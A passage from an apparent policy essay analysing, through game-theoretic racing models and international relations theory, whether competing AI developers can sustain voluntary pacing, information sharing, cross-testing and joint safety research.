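Sharing knowledge affects the race indirectly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask directly whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without being forced to. The paper is dated 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's essay on pacing.

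Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the rate at which disasters occur (the hazard) never falls as the model gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Development itself costs nothing, and since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

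When the hazard has one fixed value, λ, everywhere above the threshold, the main result is that both firms prefer pacing to racing if λ is larger than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth from racing. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, but they run the hazard λ. If both pace along the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no hazard.

A firm whose rival will never slow down faces a different comparison. By slowing to the speed of the threshold it gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth, while the rival goes on gaining. It will slow down alone only if λ exceeds this larger amount and it still holds the lead. The two amounts divide the possibilities into three regions:

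- **Low hazard, below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- **Intermediate hazard.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **High hazard, above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times no longer is.

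When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use a single number, the "effective hazard", for how dangerous a race from the threshold would be. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is set at 0.9, in the middle region. Two level firms would then both be better off pacing forever, which is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, than racing forever, which is worth about 0.34. But a firm slightly in the lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That small difference is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

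The middle region is an assurance game, so mutual reassurance could help a lot there. It could not help in the low region, where both firms prefer to race. The public might prefer that they didn't, since the model counts only lost profits and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Liability or a law, unlike an agreement between the firms, could correct for that omission. Whether reassurance would help real developers therefore depends on which region they are in. Nobody can measure the hazard well enough to say, and the companies' own estimates differ.

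The timing of a pause also matters because existing models stay dangerous during it. A pause that starts far above the threshold gives up a lot of growth and still leaves a long period of risk. A leader that far above the threshold keeps racing forever, even if both firms follow the strategies that would otherwise lead to pacing. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, developers that wait for clear proof of danger may find that a pause is no longer in their interest.

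Safety research is more helpful in this model than in the models of risk compensation. Faster progress on safety lets a pacing firm grow faster, which reduces what it would gain by racing. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A joint research programme could therefore make a slowdown easier to maintain, but it would not guarantee one, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

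Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide their newest models. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which a firm that cheats pulls ahead unseen. Pacing holds for any lag when the hazard is high, but fails for any lag when it is low. At hazards in between, pacing holds only up to a certain lag, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper boundary. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the limit in their formula is about 0.6 units of time. By then the cheating firm is 0.3 units of capability ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and its profits are about 84 per cent higher.

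They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag. The evaluator would have to be free to warn the rival company, or the public, as soon as it sees development speed up. A right to publish a report months later would shorten the lag much less.

### Three laboratories and one prize

Gan assumes that each laboratory chooses its pace once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other at every moment. He calculates how much faster three laboratories would go than under a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

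Each of the three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. The risk of a catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up, so a slower laboratory reaches each dangerous stage knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for commercial leadership, which the first to arrive is more likely to win. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins it 55 per cent of the time.

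Gan takes his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. He presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates.

The key quantity is how much one more month of delay has to reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. If all three act together, the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25 per cent a month. A laboratory acting alone asks for

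*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent a month

Here *N* is the number of laboratories. The first term reflects that a laboratory bears only a third of the industry-wide loss its haste causes, so it demands three times the reduction in hazard. The second term represents the prize, where κ is how much each month's lead improves the odds against a rival and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The prize adds 7.5 percentage points, far more than the other two considerations together.

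| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each decides alone, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

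The share of the danger that comes from the prize for speed depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory bear all the harm from its own hazard, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes only 39 per cent of the same gap. The average over both orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75.

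Restraint by one laboratory reduces risk much less than a common rule. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk is still 57 per cent. The reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again.

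Laboratories that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement on speed. Each laboratory's findings would advance everyone's models, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Kamien, Muller and Zang's sharing firms lose interest in research for much the same reason. This free-riding was a defect in their setting, where research lowered prices, but it is welcome when research creates the danger. Developers that want this effect would have to share capability findings, which they guard most closely. Sharing only safety findings would leave the prize for getting ahead in place. Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read it too.

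His model also estimates the size of risk compensation. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept to their old pace. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements he tests, this response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. On these figures, better safety research is still well worth having, which fits Modeling Cooperation's view that a net rise in risk is unlikely.

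The number of competitors also matters. With two laboratories instead of three, research falls to 11 per cent and the risk to 53 per cent. With four, research reaches its ceiling of 95 per cent and the risk is 81 per cent. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a related model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. In Gan's summary, dividing a fixed stock of resources among more firms also shifts effort towards speed. This finding conflicts with competition authorities' usual aim of increasing the number of rivals.

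Gan's numbers are less reliable than his reasoning. He set the strength of the prize to make the model produce a race at 50 per cent, so the prize's large role is partly built in. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no prize strength reproduces that race. Surveys of AI researchers, as he notes, give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The laboratories in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, so the model understates what a wait of several years would cost a company with data centres to pay for.

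The two 2026 papers disagree about whether voluntary pacing can last. Gan says it can't, because no one responds when a laboratory breaks its pledge, while Fudenberg and Koh say it can at intermediate or high hazard, because the rival notices and speeds up. An agreement between real developers would fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how quickly each could see what the other was training.

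### The models compared

| Model | Form of cooperation | Result | Assumption on which it turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Any choice between cooperating and defecting | A firm cooperates if its trust exceeds a threshold, which lower exposure reduces. | Cooperating with a cooperator pays better than exploiting it. |
| d'Aspremont and Jacquemin | Joint research budgets | Firms do more research if over half of their results leak, and less otherwise. | A rival's improvement hurts the firm. |
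| Kamien, Muller and Zang | Shared results, joint budgets, both or neither | Sharing alone weakens research most, and doing both strengthens it most. | The same, and partners that only share still set budgets selfishly. |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Openness about capabilities | Risk rises as teams learn more. | The smallest lead wins everything. |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Openness about capabilities | Public information is usually safer than private. | A small lead improves the odds without deciding the race. |
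| Trager and co-authors, in Modeling Cooperation's account | Shared safety techniques | Firms may spend part or all of the gain on capability. | Firms still have room to build something riskier. |
| Stafford and Trager | Shared discoveries in return for restraint | A laggard can agree to stay out of the race. | The laggard stays close enough to re-enter. |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Joint pacing | Pacing fails at low hazard, is one of two outcomes at intermediate hazard and survives at high hazard. | Each firm sees and answers the other's moves soon enough. |
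| Gan | A common rule on research, or full publication | Either slows the race far more than one laboratory's restraint. | Arriving first wins a large prize, and each laboratory fixes its pace once. |

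## International relations theory on why rivals cooperate

In the formal models, voluntary pacing depends largely on whether rivals notice and respond to a breach. Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem among states for decades. States have no government above them, a condition the field calls anarchy, so a state whose partner breaks a treaty can only protect itself or retaliate. States still keep many agreements on trade, extradition and weapons. Theories of how they do so may also explain what companies can do when no court will enforce their agreements.

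Part of the theory originally came from the study of companies. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, likens international institutions to the "quasi-agreements" that the economist William Fellner described among oligopolists, the few large sellers in a concentrated market. These sellers cannot enforce an understanding in court, but it still lets each of them know what to expect from the others. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, borrows from Oliver Williamson's work on how firms make their promises credible. For example, a supplier may buy machinery useful only for one customer's orders. The machinery serves as a hostage because it loses its value to the supplier if the deal collapses.

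### Companies are not states

Two developers can sign a contract to test each other's models, write in a penalty and sue if one of them breaks it. States rarely have that option. Anarchy, the absence of an authority that can enforce agreements, therefore overstates the obstacles developers face in cooperating on warnings, tests and joint research. Joint restraint is different, because American courts will generally not enforce a promise that violates antitrust law. Developers that want to slow down together are in a worse position than two states that want to limit their missiles, since the states break no law by agreeing.

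Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, points out that oligopolists would all earn more if they colluded, and that governments step in to keep them competing. This competition is bad for the sellers but good for everyone else. A dangerous race between AI developers would be different because it would harm outsiders too. Whether agreements between AI developers deserve the usual suspicion therefore depends on how dangerous the race is.

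Developers also have closer ties than most rival states. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while competing with it. A company that owns a tenth of a rival gets back a tenth of whatever the rival gains, so it loses less by helping. Most developers buy chips from Nvidia, which knows roughly how many each has bought. Staff also move between rivals, as Amodei did, which makes it harder for developers to protect their secrets but also to hide cheating.

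Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses developers building one system together, through anything from a joint engineering project to a full merger. OpenAI pledged in its 2018 charter that if a safety-minded project came close to artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Competition authorities would closely examine any merger between developers.

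Bucknall and colleagues note that companies in rival countries may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to geopolitics, such as filling different places in a supply chain or making their products work together.

The gap between states and companies is smaller than the word "anarchy" suggests. Haggard and Simmons write in *Theories of international regimes* that scholars became interested in international institutions partly because the sharp contrast between international anarchy and domestic authority seemed exaggerated, at least among advanced industrial states. Those states trade, invest in each other and live under many common rules, much as companies do. But conclusions about AI developers drawn from theories of states rest on analogy rather than on evidence about the developers themselves.

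### Harmony and deadlock

An account of how rivals overcame the temptation to cheat should first establish that they were tempted. In what Oye calls harmony, each side does what the other wants anyway. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no joint gain to secure. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that observers should first suspect deadlock when they see conflict and harmony when they see cooperation.

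Sharing information to counter model copying looks close to harmony, since a copier takes customers from all three companies. Jensen Huang's opposition to a slowdown looks more like deadlock, because Nvidia has the same interest in selling chips whatever assurances it gets about what others will do.

Keohane similarly holds that cooperation requires at least one party to adjust its behaviour to suit the others. By this definition, signing a common policy that all the signatories already follow does not count as cooperation.

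A third possibility is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but a collision is worse for both than swerving alone. Developers would be playing chicken if each thought that a race at full speed was even worse than slowing down while the other took the lead. Oye explains that repeated dealings can then make matters worse, because a driver who refuses to swerve today may frighten the other into swerving tomorrow. If a developer announces that it will never pause alone, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is stating a sensible condition for cooperation or trying to make its rival give way first.

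### Coordination and collaboration

Stein distinguished two kinds of problem in a 1982 article. In the first, the parties want to avoid the same outcome and have several ways to do so. Drivers, for example, want to avoid collisions, and it hardly matters whether they all keep left or all keep right. Once they have settled on a side, nobody gains by switching, so the solution, which Stein calls coordination, needs little policing.

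In the second, the parties prefer mutual cooperation, but each does better still by abandoning it while the others cooperate. Stein's example is trade in the 1930s. A country gained by taxing imports as long as others did not respond, but they did, and trade collapsed. Stein calls the solution collaboration, which requires ways to detect cheating and make the parties comply. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on detection during the Cold War, through a project called the Joint Verification Experiment that helped their arms control talks. They use "coordinate" and "collaborate" differently from Stein, saying that parties coordinate when they pursue a common goal separately and collaborate when they pursue it jointly.

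A common scale for rating jailbreaks is a coordination problem in Stein's sense. Suppose companies A and B each have a scale. If both adopt A's, A's benefit is 3 and B's is 2. If both adopt B's, these numbers are reversed, and if they use different scales, each gets 0. The companies can disagree over which scale to adopt, but once both use A's, nobody has to check on B, because B's benefit would drop from 2 to 0 if it switched back.

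The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a game of this kind to study a related problem, how developers could keep their future AI systems from fighting each other. If one developer moves first, the other does best to follow. If they choose at the same time, they may pick different solutions. If they choose repeatedly, each may hold out for the solution it prefers. Agreement is also easier while developers don't yet know which solution will favour them. This is a good reason to settle definitions and test methods for dangers that no company's models pose yet.

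Anthropic introduced its safety framework first, and the other companies adopted a similar format without anyone enforcing it, much as the first case would suggest. Adopting a format takes little sacrifice, but a company that applies a strict threshold can lose months of sales, and one that quietly applies it loosely gains an advantage over competitors that apply it strictly.

The games below are judgements about typical cases, and the last column gives the circumstances that would change them.

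| Form | Closest game | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | A warning costs the sender a little and helps the recipient more. Over time, every company is both sender and recipient. | If engineers need both companies' reports to find a common flaw, it becomes an assurance game. |
| Policy coordination | Coordination | Every company prefers one scale or format to several, and gains nothing by leaving it alone. | If the policy demands costly safeguards, keeping to it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. |
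| Cross-testing | Assurance game | A rival can query a released model as a customer anyway, so cheating adds little. Testing both ways exposes faults in both companies' graders. | If the models are unreleased, a cheat can learn much more, and it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. |
| Joint safety research | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Each partner would like the findings at the other's expense. | If neither can do the experiment alone, it becomes an assurance game. |
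| Joint restraint | Prisoner's dilemma with few rounds | A company that trains in secret may gain a lead that its partners cannot reverse. | If the danger is high and each can see what the others train, it becomes an assurance game. |

Cross-testing is the most debatable entry because OpenAI and Anthropic apparently abandoned their contract. An assurance game allows for that outcome, since mutual refusal is also stable. Stein thinks players in such a game need no institution if each knows the other's preferences, and he gives extradition as an example. In the nineteenth century, some states handed over fugitives on an informal assurance of reciprocity, while others wanted a treaty first. On this reading, the two companies needed only enough paperwork to reassure each other. If the drafts instead created new liabilities, they may have made the exchange less attractive than doing nothing.

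### The shadow of the future

Oye's essay introduced a collection of studies on cooperation between states, and Robert Axelrod and Keohane wrote the collection's conclusion. The contributors explain cooperation by how far the parties' interests overlap, how much they expect to deal with each other again (the "shadow of the future"), and how many of them there are.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes cooperation pay. Repetition changes this, because a company that cheats now may lose its partner's cooperation later. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. It is lower if a company is impatient, and also if the dealings may end before the next period. Suppose that each company cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again afterwards. With CC, DC and DD as the payoffs for mutual cooperation, cheating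 a cooperator and mutual defection, a company that always cooperates expects

CC + δCC + δ²CC + … = CC / (1 − δ)

A company that cheats gets DC once and DD from then on:

DC + δDD / (1 − δ)

The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (DC − CC) / (DC − DD)

The top of the fraction is what a company gains by cheating. The bottom is how much less a cheating company gets once its partner stops cooperating. With DC = 12, CC = 10 and DD = 4, the condition is δ ≥ 2/8, or 0.25. A company that cheats gains 2 once and loses 6 in every later period, so even a very impatient company should cooperate.

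This assumes that the partner notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the cheater collects 12 four times before the penalty begins. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.25, so δ must be at least about 0.71. If it goes unseen for twelve periods, δ must be at least about 0.89.

The risk that the dealings will end threatens cooperation more than a company's ordinary preference for money sooner rather than later. If a period is one month, a company with a 10 per cent annual cost of capital has a discount factor of about 0.99, which satisfies all three conditions. If cheating would go undetected for four months, this company should still cooperate unless there is more than a 29 per cent chance each month that the dealings will stop. If it would go undetected for twelve months, the limit falls to 10 per cent. A start-up that may run out of money before its next funding round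 has much less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

The same test applies to sharing warnings about flaws. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over disclosing a flaw, the payoffs were 2 for CC, 3 for DC and 0 for DD, so δ must be at least 1/3. If a company's partners take a year to notice that it is withholding warnings, δ must be at least 0.91 a month. An established company could still meet that condition, but many withheld warnings would never be discovered.

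Oye describes two further requirements for retaliation to work. The parties have to recognise cheating, which is difficult if they never defined it, as when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as a breach of détente. The parties also have to be able to respond, and a government's own arms suppliers may resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one.

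AI developers would find it especially hard to punish a partner that breaks an agreement. If a company withheld warnings, its partners would have to withhold theirs in return, which would leave that company's customers exposed to known attacks, and many safety researchers would refuse to do it. Punishing a company that broke a pause would mean resuming the race that the others had agreed was dangerous. The penalty in the formula lasts forever, and the threat of it may not be believable when it would also hurt the public and the companies that impose it. A milder rule, such as tit for tat, answers each breach once and then returns to cooperation, so a mistaken accusation does less lasting damage.

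Oye also suggests ways to lengthen the shadow of the future. The parties can divide one large exchange into many small ones, as when a buyer pays for a billion barrels of oil delivery by delivery. Two developers could swap test results in weekly batches, so a company that stopped sending would gain one week's results and lose the rest. They could also link two issues, so a company that broke one agreement would lose its benefits under another. Linking an exchange of warnings to an agreement to pause would strengthen the pause, but it would tie a probably lawful exchange to an agreement that might be illegal.

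### A race with a winner

The formula requires the payoffs to stay about the same from round to round, a condition Oye calls quite restrictive. Military budgets come close to meeting it, because a rival can respond to a small increase the next year, but a surprise attack may leave the victim unable to respond. If the first company to reach some level of AI takes most of the market, a secret training run resembles a surprise attack.

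Stafford and Trager similarly criticise repeated-game models of arms races for leaving out weapons and knowledge that accumulate. A developer that cheats for four months keeps what it learned, so its partner's retaliation does not return the two to an equal start.

A winner-takes-all race makes cooperation harder in two ways. It lowers δ, the weight a company gives to future payoffs, because the dealings may end at any time with one company ahead. It also raises DC, the payoff from cheating while the other company cooperates. Suppose that each period of cheating adds 10 percentage points to a company's chance of winning a prize worth 100. DC then rises from 12 to 22, and the minimum δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.25 to 12/18, or about 0.67. If cheating also goes undetected for four periods, the minimum rises to about 0.90.

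Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both companies know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks this matters little between states, which usually don't know when their dealings will end. Developers don't know either, but if they all came to believe that next year's models would settle the race, they might stop cooperating this year, even if they were wrong.

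Fear of disaster, by contrast, makes cooperation easier to sustain. If mutual racing is likely enough to end in catastrophe that DD falls from 4 to −10, the condition with DC at 22 drops from 0.67 to 12/32, or about 0.38. This assumes that the danger arises only when both companies race. If cheating by one company is enough to cause the catastrophe, DC falls too and cheating becomes even less attractive. Developers that disagree about the size of the prize and the danger may therefore disagree about whether an agreement can last, even if they all reason correctly.

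### The number of players

Oye argues that having more parties makes it harder to find a common interest and agree on terms, and more likely that at least one party is short-sighted, badly run or unable to recognise cheating. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep to it is 81 per cent with two companies, 53 per cent with six and 35 per cent with ten.

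Retaliation also becomes harder to target. If one of six companies breaks a pause on training and the others resume in response, the renewed race hurts the five that kept their word as well as the one that did not. Targeting is easier with information sharing, since the Frontier Model Forum could in principle stop sending reports to one member and continue to serve the rest. Clear rules also help. During the Cold War, the western allies kept a common list of goods that none of them should sell to the Soviet Union, so selling something that was not on the list gave nobody grounds to retaliate.

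Rivals can also start with a smaller group, which reaches agreement more easily but gains less and may harm those outside it. The three companies behind the planned Standards Authority have made this tradeoff, and Cohere's complaint about a cartel is the kind of reaction Oye would expect from an outsider.

Some agreements cannot shrink in this way. An embargo fails if one supplier outside it sells the goods, whereas two countries can open their markets to each other whatever the rest do. Two companies can likewise learn from cross-testing even if nobody else takes part. A pause is more like the embargo, since it loses much of its value if one capable developer stays out.

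### What institutions supply

To explain why rivals with common interests need an institution at all, Keohane starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. For example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it, say, $15,000 to stop, which leaves both better off and solves the problem without a government order.

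But Coase assumed that the law made clear who was liable, that everyone was fully informed and that bargaining cost nothing. None of these conditions holds between states, so many useful bargains never happen. Keohane concludes that states build institutions mainly to supply them. Even without the power to command its members, an institution gives them more equal information, a regular place to meet, and rules they need not renegotiate for each new case.

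Keohane expects institutions to be easier to maintain than to create, because once members have settled the terms, each further exchange takes less work to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum fits this description well. Its information-sharing agreement took about a year to work out, but a member that finds a flaw today can report it under the existing terms. The Forum may well outlast the enthusiasm that produced it in 2023.

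An institution can also help when one side knows something the other can't verify. Economists use the example of used cars, where buyers can't tell whether a car is sound, so they offer little and owners of good cars don't sell. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make the sale possible by vouching for the car. A careful AI developer faces similar doubt when it tells a rival that it has tested a model thoroughly. An evaluator that both companies trust could vouch for the claim, if a false report would damage the evaluator's reputation.

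Keohane explains institutions by the benefits their founders expect. This doesn't explain why many useful institutions never appear. If a standing arrangement to test each other's models would have helped both OpenAI and Anthropic, his theory can explain how they would have benefited, but not why they stopped short of creating one.

The comparison with oligopolists also suggests a legal risk for developers. Airlines that learn each other's plans through a trade body may keep fares high without signing an agreement. An institution that helped AI developers predict each other's release dates would make joint restraint easier, but a plaintiff could present these exchanges of information as evidence of an illegal agreement.

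### The security dilemma

Rivals may fail to cooperate because each gains by cheating, but Robert Jervis showed in 1978 that they can also end up in a dangerous race when neither wants to gain at the other's expense. A state arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour cannot be sure of its motives and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both spend more and are no safer. Jervis called this the security dilemma.

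The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a frightened state can protect itself without alarming anyone. If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states have reason to strike first. As Oye summarises Jervis, a state that buys defensive weapons gains less from a surprise attack and gives its rival less to fear. This may turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

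AI developers seem close to the bad case. Anthropic argues that careful companies must stay at the frontier, or the least careful will set the pace. To stay there, it has to train large models. A rival sees it ordering more chips and hiring more researchers, and may decide to train a larger model of its own for equally good reasons. The same chips run safety experiments and capability research, and some methods, such as training on human preferences, serve both, so neither company can easily prove that its growth is defensive.

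This suggests that AI companies could reassure worried rivals by making safety work easier to distinguish from work that gives them a lead. Evaluators inside two companies could confirm what share of its computing power each company uses for safety research, without revealing the research. A company could also put more of its safety effort into work that plainly gives it no lead, such as monitoring tools that any developer can use.

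They would do little for a rival that simply wants to win. The security dilemma explains a race between parties that would be content to be secure, but companies exist partly to take customers from each other. A developer can test which kind of rival it faces by asking whether the rival would accept a common pace that left it in second place. Stein is pessimistic about arms control for a related reason. He thinks it can end an arms race if one state will accept a somewhat inferior position, but few states will. Investors in a lagging AI developer may be just as unwilling to accept second place.

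### Relative gains

In Keohane's theory, states mostly care about their own gains. Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that they also care about who gains more, because a partner that gains more may later use that advantage against them. Keohane had partly allowed for this, noting that governments that value status may resist a mutually beneficial agreement if it helps others more.

Grieco put the objection into a formula. If V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it minds falling behind, the agreement is worth

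U = V − *k*(W − V)

Suppose a leading developer has found a way to stop models from evading their monitors. If it shares the method, a laggard with weak safeguards gains 5, because it can release a model it would otherwise have held back. The leader gains 2, from fewer accidents in the industry and something useful in return. If the leader subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains, sharing is worth 2 − 3*k* to it. It refuses to share if *k* is above 2/3, although both companies would be better off in absolute terms.

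Concern with relative gains can also weaken agreements that benefit both sides equally. In the repeated game with DC = 12, CC = 10 and DD = 4, suppose a company that cooperates while its partner cheats gets 0. The cheating company gets 12 and leads its partner by 12, so with *k* = 1, cheating is worth 24 to it. The minimum δ needed to sustain cooperation then rises from 0.25 to 14/20, or 0.70. The payoffs when both cooperate or both cheat stay the same, because neither company leads.

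Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the objection is strongest when there are only two states. With more, a state that refuses every unequal bargain may fall behind others that accept them. If five developers compete and the leader shares its method with one laggard, the leader gains 2, the laggard 5 and the other three nothing. The leader's four rivals gain 1.25 on average, which is less than the leader gains, so it should share at any value of *k*. With only three developers and the same gains from sharing, the rivals' average is 2.5, and the leader refuses only if *k* is above 4.

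Snidal's argument applies better to a private exchange than to a publication. Publishing the method gives it to all four rivals, and if each gains 5, the average gap is 3 again and the leader refuses at the same point as before. The argument is also weaker if the leader worries about only one close rival. Leading AI developers seem to watch each other more closely than the rest of the field, so the two-party case may often apply even though there are several of them.

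The parties can sometimes correct an unequal bargain. If the laggard gave the leader test results or computing power worth 1.5, each would gain 3.5 and the objection would disappear. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard offers restraint instead, which can work even when neither side can perfectly observe whether the other is keeping its promise.

What the partner gains also matters. Grieco was thinking of military power, which a partner can use against the state that helped it. If a safety method only prevents accidents, and an accident at the laggard would expose every developer to stricter rules and public anger, the leader may welcome the laggard's larger gain, which would make *k* negative. If the method also lets the laggard release a competing product sooner, as in the example, *k* is probably positive. The Frontier Model Forum's staff may be able to tell which case applies.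 Members that fear relative gains would share most readily when their closest rivals had little to gain, and would delay the warnings those rivals needed most.

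## International relations theory on how cooperation deepens

Rivals can keep an agreement for years if it requires little of them. The Frontier Model Forum's members, for example, began by exchanging what they were publishing anyway. Joint research requires much more. Scholars of international relations disagree about how rivals move from sharing information to joint research, and about whether they can do so without a way to punish those who cheat.

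### Compliance and depth

In the early 1990s, several legal scholars and political scientists observed that states keep most of their treaties, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of means or changed circumstances, and that the parties should therefore manage them through consultation, technical help and transparency instead of sanctions.

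Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the observation but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district, where the orchestras have cut 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds little difference and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

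States choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only show that they avoid difficult ones. Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far states' behavior under it departs from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe the latter, the researchers suggest estimating it roughly from the situation when the parties signed or the trend in the years before.

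The depth of a commitment depends on the baseline used to measure it. If a developer tests each new model for four weeks and has been adding a week every year, a promise to test for five weeks next year is a 25 per cent increase on the present but adds nothing to the trend. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, has a similar weakness. It cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which fitted what both sides were already planning.

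Deeper agreements are harder to keep because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each tax the other's goods at 100 per cent and agree to cut the tax. A cut of 5 per cent lasts if a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and a cut of more than about 37 per cent fails even if the punishment lasts forever.

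The history of trade rules fits this pattern. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

Good enforcement can depend on choosing a rule that inspectors can check. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Hardly anyone could see the discharges, which ran at several times the limit. In 1978 the parties began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

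An AI developer's promise to train models carefully resembles the limit on how much oil tankers may discharge at sea, which is hard to verify. A promise to run a specified monitoring program on every training cluster is closer to the requirement that tankers have separate ballast tanks, because an auditor can check that the program is there. Someone would still need the power to make a company without the program lose money, as ports can by detaining tankers without the required tanks.

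Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation, especially in trade, than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If customers began to pay more for safer models, developers might deepen their cooperation without any threat of punishment. But that would be a change in what companies want, which nobody can write into an agreement.

### Bargaining over the terms

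Rivals can enforce an agreement more easily when they expect to keep dealing with each other and value future gains, a condition known as a long shadow of the future. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that this condition can also make it harder to agree on terms, because each rival has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers when the agreement will last a long time.

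In his model, two parties can choose between two deals that divide a benefit of 1 a year. The first party receives *x* a year under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other. Until one gives way, going without an agreement costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year. They discount the future at a rate *r*, so a low *r* means that they care a great deal about later years. If neither gives way at once, the average delay is

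(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

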